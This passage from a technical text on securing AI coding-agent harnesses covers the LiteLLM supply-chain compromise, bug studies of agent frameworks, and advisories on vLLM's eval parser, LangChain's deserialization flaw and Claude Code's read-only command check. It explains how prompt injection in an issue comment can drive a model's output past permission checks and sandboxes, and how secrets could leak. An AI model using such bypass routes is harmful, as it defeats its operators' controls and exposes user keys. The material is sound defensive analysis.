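Paganini (2026) reported in *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* that the malicious code searched for SSH keys (which give access to remote machines), cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and `.env` files. The code also installed a back door that contacted a remote server for further instructions. Paganini put LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month.

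The attackers started their code in two ways. VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* lists a modified `proxy_server.py` in both versions. Code in that file runs when a program loads that part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 also contained `litellm_init.pth`. Whenever Python starts, it runs any import commands in files of this type, so this version could attack programs that shared the Python installation but never used LiteLLM.

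This second method also led researchers at FutureSearch to the attack, according to the security firm Integrity360. The malicious file started another copy of Python, which read the file and started another copy, and so on until the machine crashed.

LiteLLM's developers say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, which would mean until roughly 11:20. Integrity360 gives the same time for the first version's appearance but places the discovery at 11:48, so the versions may have been available for longer than the developers reported. LiteLLM later reported that its team had checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering, and that an outside firm had reviewed the result.

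If the harness of the developer in the running example had loaded one of these versions on her laptop, the code could have read `.env` and her keys immediately. It would not have needed a prompt injection or a tool call, so her policy engine could not have stopped it, even with perfect rules. Her arrangement with the push server would have protected her better, because the code could not have reached the key to the hosting site or the attackers' server. However, the code could still have put the passwords from `.env` in a prompt or in the next change she approved.

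Whether users received the malicious code depended largely on how they chose versions. Anyone who installed the newest LiteLLM during that window was exposed. Users of the official Docker image, which packages LiteLLM with everything it needs, were not exposed because LiteLLM's developers had fixed the exact version of each dependency in it. Fixing versions delays security updates as well as attacks, so it only helps if someone regularly decides which updates to accept.

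LiteLLM's developers believe that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that ran in their build process. LiteLLM does not load Trivy when it runs, and Trivy would not appear in any agent's dependency tree. Yet a fault in Trivy led to malicious code inside LiteLLM, so by the membership test, the tools that build and publish a package belong to the TCB along with the package.

### What a line count leaves out

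A raw count can overstate the size of the TCB because it includes code that can't break the policy. OpenCode runs its interface and its core as separate programs that exchange messages. If the interface has no access to the repository key, a display fault can't push anything by itself, and up to three-fifths of the code might drop out of the TCB. Less code drops out when the policy depends on the developer's approval, because a faulty interface could show her one command and approve another. The part that displays requests and sends back her answers therefore has to stay in the TCB.

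More often the count is too low. *MicroHasTEE* (2026) describes a system for programming small Arm processors in Haskell. It is unrelated to AI, but its account of a TCB is unusually complete. The developers wrote 4,548 lines. They also counted 8,644 lines in the software that runs Haskell programs on the device and 13,258 in all the library modules that the build loads, directly or indirectly. Together these come to about 26,000 lines, about a sixth of which the developers wrote themselves. The total excludes the compiler and three other standard tools, which also have to be correct. The library figure is an overestimate, because the compiler discards definitions that the program never uses.

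The same exercise for mini-SWE-agent would start from its 5,000 lines and add LiteLLM, all of LiteLLM's dependencies, the Python interpreter and the operating system. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines, although any one machine uses only a fraction of them. By comparison, the difference between a harness of 5,000 lines and one of 500,000 may seem negligible.

The size of the harness still matters. The operating system is roughly the same under every harness, so it does not affect the choice between them. Many people have also examined and attacked the operating system over decades, whereas the harness is much newer and its code handles text written by strangers. An attacker who can comment on issue 412 reaches the harness's parser and permission checks directly, but needs a separate flaw to reach the kernel.

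Line counts also don't measure how much authority code has. In mini-SWE-agent, the few lines that pass a command to the shell matter more to security than thousands of lines of display code in a larger product. Some of what determines a harness's behaviour is also outside its source. OpenAI delivers Codex's prompts and some of its tool settings from its own servers, and can change them without releasing a new version of the program. A reviewer who wants to exclude those settings from the TCB has to show that no value the server could send would loosen a check.

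Finally, a review applies to only one version. Between the end of March and July 2026, Claude Code's version number rose 118 steps, from 2.1.88 to 2.1.206. Even if a team had read all 512,664 lines, it would have reviewed a program that most users no longer ran.

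## What studies of fixed bugs show about agent frameworks

Fixed bugs are a better guide than a line count to the mistakes a reviewer should look for, because a line count only measures how much code there is to read. A framework that shares a process with the permission checks is part of the TCB, so its bugs matter to any agent built on it.

*Dissecting Bug Triggers and Failure Modes in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examines 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks. LangChain and LangGraph arrange an agent's work as a chain or graph of steps. CrewAI and AutoGen coordinate groups of agents. In SmolAgents, the model mostly acts by writing code, which an executor runs.

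### Sampling and labelling the bugs

Zhang and colleagues counted only defects in a framework's own source code. They left out application bugs, where a developer misuses the framework or makes a mistake in code built on it, and task failures, where all the code works as intended but the model gets the answer wrong.

The researchers started with closed GitHub issues from the five projects. They kept those that maintainers had labelled as bugs and marked as completed, and that linked to a code change. By the cutoff on 11 August 2025, this gave 820 candidates, 419 of them from LangChain. To keep LangChain from dominating, they drew 100 of its issues at random, which left 501. They then read each issue and removed duplicates, reports that covered several bugs, and issues whose fixes touched only test code or side products such as AutoGen Studio. Of the 409 that remained, 146 came from AutoGen,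 88 from LangChain, 81 from SmolAgents, 77 from CrewAI and 17 from LangGraph.

These counts don't measure the frameworks' relative quality, because the projects differ in size, in number of users and probably in how carefully their developers link issues to fixes. The counts are also not rates per line of code, so they can't be combined with the sizes in the previous section to predict how many bugs a harness contains. Zhang and colleagues say that they wanted to build a set of categories, not to estimate how common each one is, and they acknowledge that resolved issues exclude silent and unreported failures. This gap matters for security because a control that has silently stopped working may never produce a bug report.

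Two of the researchers independently labelled each bug by symptom, root cause and affected component, and they refined the categories after each batch. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.68 in the first batch and 0.96 in the second, then stayed above 0.89. The work took six person-months.

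### Five layers, and which fixes came with tests

To compare frameworks with different designs, Zhang and colleagues divided each one into the same five layers:

- Orchestration defines the agents and their tasks, the order in which they work and the conditions for stopping.
- Intelligence handles the exchange with the model. It includes the prompts, the adapters for different providers and the parsers that turn replies into data structures.
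- Knowledge manages memory, stored state and retrieved documents.
- Action covers tools, code executors and the delegation of work to other agents.
- Infrastructure runs the execution loop, carries messages between agents and monitors what happens.

There is no security layer, so a permission check could be in the Action layer, just before a tool runs, or in the Orchestration layer, as one step of a workflow.

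General programming faults, which could occur in any software, made up 52% of the bugs. Unhandled cases were the most common kind, at 12% of all bugs. For example, AutoGen did not support PowerShell, a scripting language, so it gave PowerShell code the wrong file extension, and its own executor rejected it.

Another 22% were specific to agents. In 48 bugs, the framework was incompatible with the model or the provider's software. In 24, it mishandled the model's input, such as the prompt or conversation history, and in 16 it coordinated the work wrongly. Documentation errors, mostly in example code, accounted for 12%. The rest came from dependencies, the environment or user mistakes.

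Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing testing and debugging methods can deal with most of these defects. That is plausible for the ordinary half. The agent-specific bugs are harder, because a developer needs to know how a particular model behaves to see that anything is wrong. In one LangChain bug, the Qwen3 model sent a tool call in pieces and left the name and identifier out of the later ones, and the framework failed to join them. (The next section covers what an attacker can do with faults in parsers.)

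The Intelligence layer had the most bugs, 25% of the 409 in the sample, followed by Orchestration with 20%. But only 47% of the Intelligence fixes came with a test, compared with 66% for Orchestration and 61% for Action. Developers therefore fixed about 54 bugs in the model-facing code without adding a test that would catch the bug if it returned. Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers lack good tools for simulating a model in tests.

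The distributions of bug symptoms, causes and components are fairly similar across the frameworks. Zhang and colleagues compared them using a similarity score, 1 − √JSD, where JSD (the Jensen-Shannon divergence) measures how far two distributions lie from their average. A score of 0 means that two distributions don't overlap, and 1 means that they are identical. The scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.88.

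They also took 35 of the bugs and looked for the same faults in newer versions of the other frameworks, such as LangChain 1.2.7. They found a counterpart for 16 of them, or 46%, and in 11 cases triggered the fault by adapting the original code. The share would probably be lower for a random sample, because they chose bugs partly for being easy to adapt. The sample ends in August 2025, but the experiment gives some reassurance about its age, since faults of the same kinds were present in later releases.

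### Bugs that would defeat a security control

Zhang and colleagues labelled the bugs by their effect on ordinary use and did not study security. But several of their categories describe how a security control could fail if the bug were in that control's code. The table's first three columns follow their definitions, and the last is an inference from them.

| Category | Type of label | What goes wrong | Control that could fail |
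|---|---|---|---|
| User configuration ignored | Symptom (14 bugs) | The framework accepts a setting, which then has no effect | A sandbox limit or approval rule that the developer believes is on |
| Missing parameter forwarding | Cause | An optional value never reaches the code that needs it | A restriction set for the whole agent but absent where the tool runs |
| Wrong control flow | Cause | Steps run in the wrong order or under the wrong conditions | A permission check that runs too late or not at all |
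| Missing check | Cause | Code runs without confirming that its inputs exist or are valid | A policy engine that treats missing rules as permission |
| Incomplete or incorrect trace | Symptom (12 bugs) | The log omits or garbles part of the run | An audit or alarm that relies on the log |

The rows overlap because every bug has both a symptom and a cause. For example, a setting may have no effect because a function failed to forward it.

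In the example of the ignored setting, a LangChain user set `num_gpu=4` for a component that converts text into lists of numbers, expecting it to run on GPUs. The setting had no effect, and all the work ran on the CPU. The only harm was slowness, which is easy to notice. If the ignored setting had been "no network access", the agent would have worked at least as well as before, and the developer would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

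A CrewAI bug comes closer to a security failure, although Zhang and colleagues classify it as a documentation fault. When users of other companies' models turned on planning, CrewAI silently sent the planning request to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The user who reported the bug noticed it because the request failed with an authentication error. On a machine with a valid OpenAI key, the request would presumably have succeeded and sent text from the task to a company the user had not chosen. The secrecy policy in the running example forbids sending private files to any other computer, so a silent change of model provider could violate it.

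The study gives no worked example of missing parameter forwarding. Suppose the developer starts her agent with `allow_network=False`. The function that receives this value calls a second function to prepare the sandbox but doesn't pass the value on. The second function uses its own default, `allow_network=True`. Python raises no error because the parameter is optional. Zhang and colleagues note that such faults rarely cause errors but may silently affect later steps.

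A real LangGraph bug had a similar effect, though the study classifies it as faulty handling of context. A developer can place one workflow inside another. LangGraph created new runtime information for the inner workflow without merging in the outer workflow's information, so the inner workflow could not access it. If an application kept the user's identity or permissions there, the inner workflow would have run without them.

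The study also defines wrong control flow but doesn't describe a case in detail. Two other bugs show what happens when a framework mishandles the order of work. In AutoGen, a workflow manager tracked loops incorrectly, so no agent started and the workflow ended early. In SmolAgents, a user asked a manager agent to run two web searches in parallel, and it returned a final answer before all the results were in. The AutoGen failure is safer because no agent ran. The SmolAgents failure would be dangerous if one of the parallel tasks were a security review, since the answer could go out before the review was finished.

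The danger of a missing check depends on what the code does by default. Suppose the developer's permission file fails to load and the policy engine receives an empty list. An engine that allows every request unless a rule forbids it will allow the push, while one that requires a rule permitting the request will refuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the second design, which they called "fail-safe defaults". They argued that its mistakes tend to appear as refusals, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in the first design lets a request through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

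An incomplete trace can hide a forbidden action, though it doesn't let one through. AutoGen's log entry for a model call left out the list of tools available to the model, so an investigator could not tell from the log whether the model had been offered a dangerous tool. Zhang and colleagues adapted another AutoGen logging bug to LangChain and found that saved chat histories lost the details of tool calls. LangChain's maintainers acknowledged the problem but, instead of fixing it, suggested moving to LangGraph's newer memory system.

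A bug in one of these categories is a vulnerability only if an attacker can trigger the fault or find a victim whose system already has it. Zhang and colleagues could identify the trigger for 273 bugs, and in 251 of them (92%) it involved the configuration, such as the choice of model or tool. Run-time input played a part in 56, and the form of a model's reply was a trigger in only 12 of these. (A bug can have several triggers.) The stranger who comments on issue 412 cannot choose the developer's configuration, but if it already disables a check, the stranger only has to get the model to request the forbidden action.

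*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) provides the researchers' labels in a public dataset. Someone could use it to record whether each bug affected a security control and, if so, whether that control failed by allowing or by refusing.

### Application bugs and user reports

*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon et al., 2026) studied applications built on agent frameworks, using 1,268 posts and code samples from GitHub, the Hugging Face forums and Stack Overflow. It excluded GitHub repositories maintained by the framework developers. Some framework faults remain in the data, because an application can fail when a library it uses has a bug.

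Like Zhang and colleagues' study, *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the frameworks' own repositories, but it covers much more. Its 5,669 bug reports come from LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and MetaGPT and date from January 2023 to March 2026. They include open as well as closed issues, and failures where the user called or configured the framework incorrectly, so the study covers both framework code and its use. To compare the frameworks with older machine-learning software, Zhu and colleagues randomly sampled 250 reports from each framework except MetaGPT. The percentages below come from that sample.

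| Study | Code examined | Main cause or type of bug | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Framework core | General programming faults, 52% | 54% |
| Islam and colleagues | Mostly applications | Logic bugs, 23% on Stack Overflow and 30% on GitHub | 61% on Stack Overflow and 47% on GitHub |
| Zhu and colleagues | Frameworks and how people use them | Misconfiguration, 19% | 5.5% |

Islam and colleagues found that missing or incorrect control flow caused about 41% of the GitHub bugs and 23% of those on Stack Overflow, which is their most relevant result for someone building a harness. Their examples include a missing `if` condition and a condition that tests the wrong variable. A developer who adds a permission rule to a framework often writes this sort of conditional code, and even a flawless framework would not protect her from a mistake in it.

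Zhang and colleagues report that 54% of bugs cause crashes, while Zhu and colleagues, who studied largely the same frameworks, report 5.5%. Much of the gap probably comes from how they define a crash. Zhang and colleagues count any exception that produces an error message. Zhu and colleagues count only cases where a program fails to start, stops unexpectedly or can no longer perform its core function, so they may not count a tool call that throws an exception if the agent carries on. They put 76% of their sample under "incorrect functionality", a broad category that includes wrong and missing results. Their five labellers also agreed less about symptoms than about anything else they labelled, with a kappa of 0.60 before discussion.

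The samples differ too. An error message often points to the faulty line, so developers may fix crashes more readily than silent failures, which would raise the share of crashes among fixed bugs. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier study, *A Characterization Study of Bugs in LLM Agent Workflow Orchestration Frameworks*, found crashes in 31.8% of the bugs from LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack, a share that falls in between. The proportion of framework bugs that fail silently is therefore still uncertain. It matters because a silent failure could leave a control switched off for months.

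The two framework studies found similar rates for one small category of bug. In 3.7% of the sample studied by Zhu and colleagues, the framework accepted an input or setting and then failed to act on it, with no error. Zhang and colleagues found that ignored settings made up 3.4% of their sample. The definitions are not identical, and some of the same reports may appear in both samples, so this is not independent confirmation. Still, silently ignored settings appear to be an uncommon but recurring fault.

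Neither figure measures how often the ignored setting was a security setting. Zhu and colleagues removed security advisories that described a theoretical weakness without an observed failure. This made sense for a study of functionality, but it excludes vulnerabilities that someone found by reading the code before they caused a failure.

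## Parsers of model output as trusted code

Zhang and colleagues found the most bugs in the Intelligence layer, which includes the parsers that turn a model's replies into tool calls. In everyday use, a parser bug usually causes a tool call to fail. It can also be a security problem, because the parser handles hostile input. Through prompt injection, the stranger who comments on issue 412 can influence what reaches the parser on the developer's laptop.

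This influence is indirect, because the stranger has to get the model to reproduce a particular text, and the model may ignore the request or garble the text. With an untrusted model, though, the designer has to assume that one attempt will work. Web server developers have known for decades that requests come from strangers, but a model's reply is easier to mistake for the system's own data because it comes from a service the developer chose and pays for.

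### From the reply to a running command

In the running example, the model's reply included a request to run `git push origin fix-412`. Several pieces of code interpret that text before git starts.

1. Finding the tool call. A reply can mix prose with tool calls, and each family of models has its own way of marking where a call begins and ends. The documentation of vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models on a server, lists 21 parsers, mostly one per family. Even one family may need several formats: vllm-mlx's *vllm_mlx.tool_parsers.qwen_tool_parser*, from a similar program, accepts three for Qwen models. Things can go wrong already at this step. GitLab's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025) describes a vLLM parser whose search pattern for tool calls was so complex that an attacker could use it to slow the service down or make it unavailable.

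2. Decoding. The parser separates the name of the operation from its arguments and converts each argument to the right type, such as a number or a list. Parsers often guess when the text is malformed. If a reply breaks off in the middle of a call, vllm-mlx's *qwen3_xml_tool_parser* adds the missing closing tags so that the harness can still use it. Hugging Face's *qwen3coder_tool_parser*, a copy of a parser for the Qwen3-Coder model, turns any true-or-false value other than "true" into false. If a tool had an option called `dry_run` and the model set it to "yes", the tool would do the work for real.

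3. Checking against a schema. A schema lists the arguments that a tool accepts and the type of each. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count schema validators in the TCB and warn about ambiguous types and arguments smuggled past the check. For a shell tool, though, even a perfect validator achieves little. The schema requires the command to be a string, and every command is a string.

4. Rebuilding objects. Many frameworks turn the decoded data into objects of their own, such as a message or a tool call. They may also save these objects and load them again in a later turn.

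5. Interpreting the command for the permission check. If the developer's rules mention particular commands, the policy engine has to work out from the text which programs will run and with what options.

6. Interpreting the command in the shell. The shell reads the same text again from the start, by its own rules. It splits the command into words, fills in the values of variables, expands patterns such as `*.txt` and starts one or more programs.

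Many parser bugs along this chain cannot break a security policy. If a parser misreads a request, and the policy engine and the shell both use the misread version, the effect is the same as if the model had requested something else, which the harness must handle safely anyway. A parser bug becomes a vulnerability when the parser itself does something harmful with the text before any check, or when the policy engine approves one action and the shell performs another. The maintainers of vLLM, LangChain and Claude Code have each published an advisory about such a bug.

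### Text that a parser ran as code

vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder passed some of the model's text to `eval()`, a Python function that runs a string as program code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) dates the advisory to 21 August 2025, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), a later entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives more detail.

The parser needed to turn text such as `[1, 2, 3]` into a Python list. `eval()` can do this because a written-out list is a valid Python expression, but it also runs any other Python expression. The mistake was to assume that the text of an argument would always be a plain value. The parser reached this code if the server's operator had turned on tool calling and chosen the Qwen3-Coder parser, and if the argument's type was missing or unrecognized. The copy on Hugging Face suggests that such a call gets written as a fallback. For arguments that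 should be objects, it first tries to read the text as JSON and uses `eval()` only if that fails.

Any user with access to the server could run code on it by getting the model to put that code in a tool call's argument. OSV rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists 0.10.1.1 as the first fixed version, but doesn't describe the fix. Python's `ast.literal_eval` is a safer choice, since it accepts only plain values such as numbers, strings and lists. The parser in vllm-mlx uses it as a fallback for complex types.

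A policy engine on the laptop could not have prevented this, because the code ran on the server while the parser was still preparing the tool call. The developer in the running example would have been fairly safe, since the model provider's servers are outside the TCB for both of her policies. But if her company ran vLLM itself and allowed private files to go to that server, the parser would be in the TCB for the secrecy policy, and one user's request could run code on a machine that handled everyone's prompts.

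vLLM is not the only project with holes of this severity. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution across 11 frameworks, though they do not say how many were in parsers.

### Data that LangChain mistook for objects

LangChain can save its objects as text and load them again. The saved text also contains ordinary dictionaries, so LangChain marks its own objects with a reserved key, `lc`, to tell the two apart.

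The functions that save data, `dumps()` and `dumpd()`, left an ordinary dictionary unchanged even if it contained the reserved key `lc`. When `load()` read the text back, it treated the dictionary as a saved LangChain object and built that object. The developers had assumed that LangChain's saved output was safe to load because only LangChain would write the reserved key, but that output could include text from a model. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), which rates the flaw at 9.3 out of 10, the most common route was through extra fields in the model's response, which an attacker could control by prompt injection. Some of LangChain's streaming and chat-history functions saved and reloaded data internally, so an application could be vulnerable even if its developer had never called `load()`.

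An attacker could exploit this in two ways. A dictionary that looked like a stored secret made `load()` read an environment variable, where many developers keep the keys to paid services. The key then became part of the ordinary conversation data, where a later step might display it or send it elsewhere. The attacker could also make `load()` create one of LangChain's own objects with settings the attacker chose. Some of these objects contact the network or touch files as soon as they are created. Neither attack needed a tool call, so a permission check on tool calls would not have stopped either one.

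MITRE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists `langchain-core` 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as the first fixed versions. These versions save an ordinary dictionary that has an `lc` key by wrapping it in a second marker, which `load()` removes without building an object. The developers also stopped `load()` from reading environment variables by default, limited which objects it may build, and blocked a type of template that can run code. OSV's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) describes the same fault in LangChain's JavaScript version.

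Even after these changes, OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) reported in May 2026 that some older functions still called `load()` with the broadest list of permitted objects, and that attackers had another way around the wrapping. The maintainers fixed the second problem and decided to retire the older functions. LangChain's current documentation, *load*, tells developers to treat saved text as "executable configuration rather than plain text". It also describes the default list of permitted objects as unsafe for text from an untrusted source and recommends allowing only chat messages.

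The problem resembles prompt injection because one stream of text carries both data and instructions to build objects. LangChain's developers can fix it by making the format unambiguous, which nobody has managed to do for prompts.

### A command that Claude Code and the shell read differently

Claude Code runs some shell commands, such as those that list the files in a folder, without asking the user, because they only read information. To recognise such a command, Claude Code has to interpret the command's text before the shell does.

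Claude Code's check for read-only commands depended on splitting each command into words and options just as the shell would. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) reports that errors in parsing short options and `$IFS`, a shell variable that determines which characters separate words, allowed a command to pass as read-only and then run arbitrary code. To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker had to get text into the model's context, for example through a comment on a public issue. Version 1.0.93 fixes the flaw, but the advisory does not explain how.

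Four more advisories from August 2025 to February 2026 attribute similar flaws to errors in command parsing: OSV's *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025) for `echo`, OSV's *GHSA-qxfv-fcpc-w36x* (2025) for `rg`, OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025) for `sed` and OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026) for `find`. These advisories suggest that repairing the checker one command at a time is a slow way to make it parse commands as the shell does. They don't mean that Claude Code is less secure than other harnesses, some of which have no such check.

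Claude Code's documentation now describes a more cautious checker, which splits a compound command into parts and requires permission for each. The checker prompts the user if it cannot fully parse a command, if the command is longer than 10,000 characters, or if the command changes `IFS`.

Rules that users write about commands can also miss some forms of a command. If the developer used Claude Code and set a rule to ask her about every command beginning with `git push`, the rule would miss a push with an option between `git` and `push`. Whether Claude Code asked her about that push would depend on her other settings. Anthropic warns that a rule of this kind "isn't a security boundary around the program". Her push server would still protect the other repositories, because it never reads the command.

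### Recognising input before acting on it

A branch of security research called language-theoretic security, or LangSec, studies faults of this kind. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) uses the theory of formal languages to analyse how programs handle input. A formal language is a precisely defined set of strings, usually given by a grammar. A recogniser is a program that accepts every string in the set and rejects all others.

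LANGSEC's *Language-theoretic Security* states that designers of software that takes untrusted input should define all valid input as a formal language and write the input-handling code as a recogniser for it. The program should act on the input only after the recogniser has accepted all of it. If the checks are scattered through the program instead, some code will act on the first half of a message before other code finds a fault in the second half.

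The recogniser should also be no more powerful than the language requires. The slides *Stopping 0 Days with Formal Languages* describe any extra computing power in input-handling code as "privilege given away to attacker". For example, vLLM's parser needed to recognise only a few kinds of value, but it used `eval()`, which evaluates any Python expression.

Simple grammars are preferable when two components must agree on which inputs are valid, because a designer can prove that they agree. With a complicated grammar, the designer may have to rely on tests. Regular grammars, the simplest standard class, can describe a fixed sequence of fields but not unlimited nesting, and a program can always determine whether two of them describe the same language. No program can do this for every pair of context-free grammars, which allow unlimited nesting.

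A parser differential occurs when two programs read the same text differently, so that what one checks is not what the other runs. Sassaman and colleagues formally described how attackers exploit these differences, and called the technique a parse tree differential attack.

Suppose a garden's watering system takes commands such as `water bed=3 minutes=10`. A rule limits watering to 15 minutes. One programmer wrote the checker that enforces the rule, and another wrote the program that opens the valves. If a name appears twice in a command, the checker uses the first value and the valve program uses the last.

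| Command | Checker reads | Valve program reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `water bed=3 minutes=10` | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | Allowed, correctly |
| `water bed=3 minutes=40` | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | Refused, correctly |
| `water bed=3 minutes=10 minutes=40` | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | Allowed, and the rule fails |
| `water bed=3 minutes=40 minutes=10` | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | Refused without need |

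Let *C*(*s*) be the action that the checker reads in a command *s*, let *E*(*s*) be the action that the valve program carries out, and let *P* be the set of permitted actions. The check is sound if, for every *s*,

*C*(*s*) ∈ *P* implies *E*(*s*) ∈ *P*.

The command with 10 followed by 40 violates this condition, while the one with 40 followed by 10 satisfies it and is merely less convenient for the gardener. Both programmers chose a reasonable convention, and neither program's own tests would reveal a fault.

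The LangSec remedy is to write down a grammar and reject everything outside it:

*command* = `water bed=` *digit* ` minutes=` *digit* [*digit*]

The square brackets mean that the second digit is optional. A recogniser for this grammar rejects both commands with a repeated name. The checker can then pass the numbers 3 and 10 to the valve program instead of the original text, so the valve program has no text to misread.

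Real differentials, in which two pieces of code treat the same data differently, can be harmless. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how vLLM converted an empty message into a list that contained an empty piece of text. Kimi K2's prompt template expected plain text, so it inserted the printed form of the list and produced a badly formed prompt.

Many parsers of model output do the opposite of what LangSec recommends, because their developers want as many tool calls as possible to succeed. vllm-mlx's Qwen parser, which adds missing tags, is 1,559 lines long (*vllm_mlx.tool_parsers.qwen3_xml_tool_parser*). An agent needs such leniency less than most software does, since the harness can report the error to the model and let it try again. Retrying takes an extra turn, and a weak model may fail repeatedly, but the parser is simpler and no longer has to guess what malformed output means.

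The rule is much harder to apply to shell commands. What a command does can depend on the values of variables when it runs, which no grammar can determine from the text. A checker can accept a small part of the shell's language and refuse everything else, but it will then interrupt users over harmless commands. Docs.rs' *runok 0.2.0*, which describes a permission tool, criticizes Claude Code for asking for confirmation when the model merely puts a comment above a `git log` command. The tool uses a full grammar for the Bash shell and should refuse fewer commands needlessly, but that grammar becomes part of the TCB and is still a separate program from the shell that runs the command.

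### Constrained decoding

Another approach is to stop the model from producing malformed tool calls in the first place. A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model picks one. In constrained decoding, a grammar engine works out the set *A* of tokens that could still lead to a valid tool call. The software then replaces the model's probability *p*(*t*) for each token *t* with

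*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*) if *t* is in *A*, and *p*′(*t*) = 0 otherwise,

where the sum covers every token *u* in *A*. An invalid token therefore has no chance of selection, whatever the prompt contains. An automated answer in the forum thread *How does `tool_choice` effect vllm?* explains that vLLM constrains replies to the tool's schema in this way when the harness requires a tool call.

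If the engine works correctly and the reply doesn't hit a length limit, the result always has the right form. This makes agents more reliable, and parsers no longer need to be lenient. It does much less for security, because a well-formed request can still be harmful. For example, a shell tool's schema accepts both a command that pushes the fix and one that uploads `.env` to a stranger's server, because both are strings.

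Constrained decoding would not reliably have prevented any of the faults described above. A schema that gives an argument no type does not limit what the model writes there, and an untyped argument was one of the conditions for reaching `eval()` in vLLM. A dictionary containing `lc` is valid JSON, so a grammar would exclude it only if it forbade extra keys. The commands that Claude Code misread were valid shell commands, so a shell grammar would have allowed them.

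A grammar can enforce a rule when the permitted choices form a short, fixed list. If a tool has an argument for the repository and the schema allows only one value, the model cannot output any other. But the developer can rely on this only if she trusts the grammar engine and the server it runs on. The engine needs the token probabilities, so with a commercial model it runs on the provider's machines, and a fault there could still send back any text. Unless the harness checks the repository again when the reply arrives, the TCB for her push policy includes the engine and the provider's servers.

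The engine is itself a parser, and its task is difficult because it must convert each tool's schema into a grammar and then apply that grammar to every token. The schema may come from a tool server that a stranger wrote, so the engine also handles untrusted input.

### Structured arguments instead of command strings

The differential between Claude Code and the shell arose because both interpreted the same string. The harness can avoid this by starting the program directly, without a shell, and giving the operating system the program's name and a list of arguments. For the push in the running example, the list would be `git`, `push`, `origin`, `fix-412`. The policy engine checks the same list that git receives. A semicolon or a dollar sign in an argument has no special meaning because no shell reads it.

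git still interprets its own arguments, though. Some of its options make it run a program that the caller names, as Anthropic points out, so a rule that allows git with any arguments allows far more than version control. A narrower operation is safer. The push server could accept only a branch name and build the rest of the command itself. A suitable grammar for the name would be one lower-case letter followed by up to 39 lower-case letters, digits or hyphens. Because the name has to start with a letter, git cannot mistake it for an option, which would start with a hyphen. A reviewer can check this rule in a minute, and it needs no knowledge of how a shell works.

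Anthropic calls Claude Code rules about the arguments of a shell command "fragile". For example, a rule meant to restrict the download program `curl` to one site fails if the command puts an option before the address or stores the address in a variable. Anthropic recommends blocking such programs and using Claude Code's separate web-fetching tool, for which the user can list the permitted sites. Anthropic also warns that using this tool doesn't prevent the model from reaching other sites if it can still access the network through the shell.

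Structured arguments can also produce mismatches when one thing has several names. Claude Code lets users forbid a particular value of a tool's argument, such as the model that a helper agent should use. The rule compares the exact text, so a rule that forbids the short name "opus" does not match the same model's full identifier. It also does not match when the argument is missing and the tool uses a default. A list of permitted values avoids both problems if the harness also rejects calls that omit the argument.

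Structured arguments make an agent less flexible. In a shell, a model can use one command to run the tests, keep only the lines that mention an error and save them to a file. Without a shell, it needs three tool calls, or a tool that someone wrote for the purpose. Coding agents rely heavily on such combinations, and a developer cannot predict every one that a task will need. L3M nevertheless bans shells altogether.

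Rules on tool calls also do not govern the processes those calls start, as a lecture from UT Austin points out, so the developer still needs a sandbox. The command to run a project's tests is simple and fixed, but the tests can contain any code, including code the model has just written.

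## Vulnerability reports on tool servers, project settings and sandboxes

A developer who replaces the shell with narrow operations depends less on parsers and more on the programs that carry out those operations, which are often tool servers. She also depends on whoever wrote the project settings files her harness reads, and on the software that enforces the sandbox. Since 2025, researchers have reported flaws involving tool servers, project settings and sandboxes.

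### The authority of a tool server

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains that an MCP server's authority depends on where it runs. The harness starts a local server as a separate process under the user's account, so the server can read the user's files and environment variables. A remote server is a web service, often on a rented cloud platform, with access to the databases, files or accounts its operator has connected. The MCP specification makes authentication optional, and anyone who finds a remote server without it can list and call the server's operations.

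Suppose the developer in the running example adds a local server with one operation, which reads a file in her project. When the model requests the operation, the harness shows her the request and she approves it. Her approval determines whether the harness passes the request on, but it does not limit the server, which can open any file that she can. MCP lets a harness tell a server which folders to work in, but *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protocol leaves enforcement to each server or to the environment around it. The server is therefore in the TCB for her secrecy policy, and also for her push policy if it can read the key to the hosting site.

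Huang and colleagues give a condition that a tool *t* should meet. Let Reach(*t*) be the set of file reads and writes that an attacker could cause by influencing the tool's arguments, and let *B*(*t*) be the set that the tool's description and its deployment justify. The condition is

Reach(*t*) ⊆ *B*(*t*).

The difficulty is that *B*(*t*) is often only implied. A tool that reads any file on the machine and a tool that reads only one project's files may both take a path as their argument, but only the project tool needs to check that the path is inside the project.

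### Flaws in the reference servers

The MCP project publishes reference servers that show developers how to implement the protocol. Two of them, the filesystem server and the git server, have had flaws that broke this condition.

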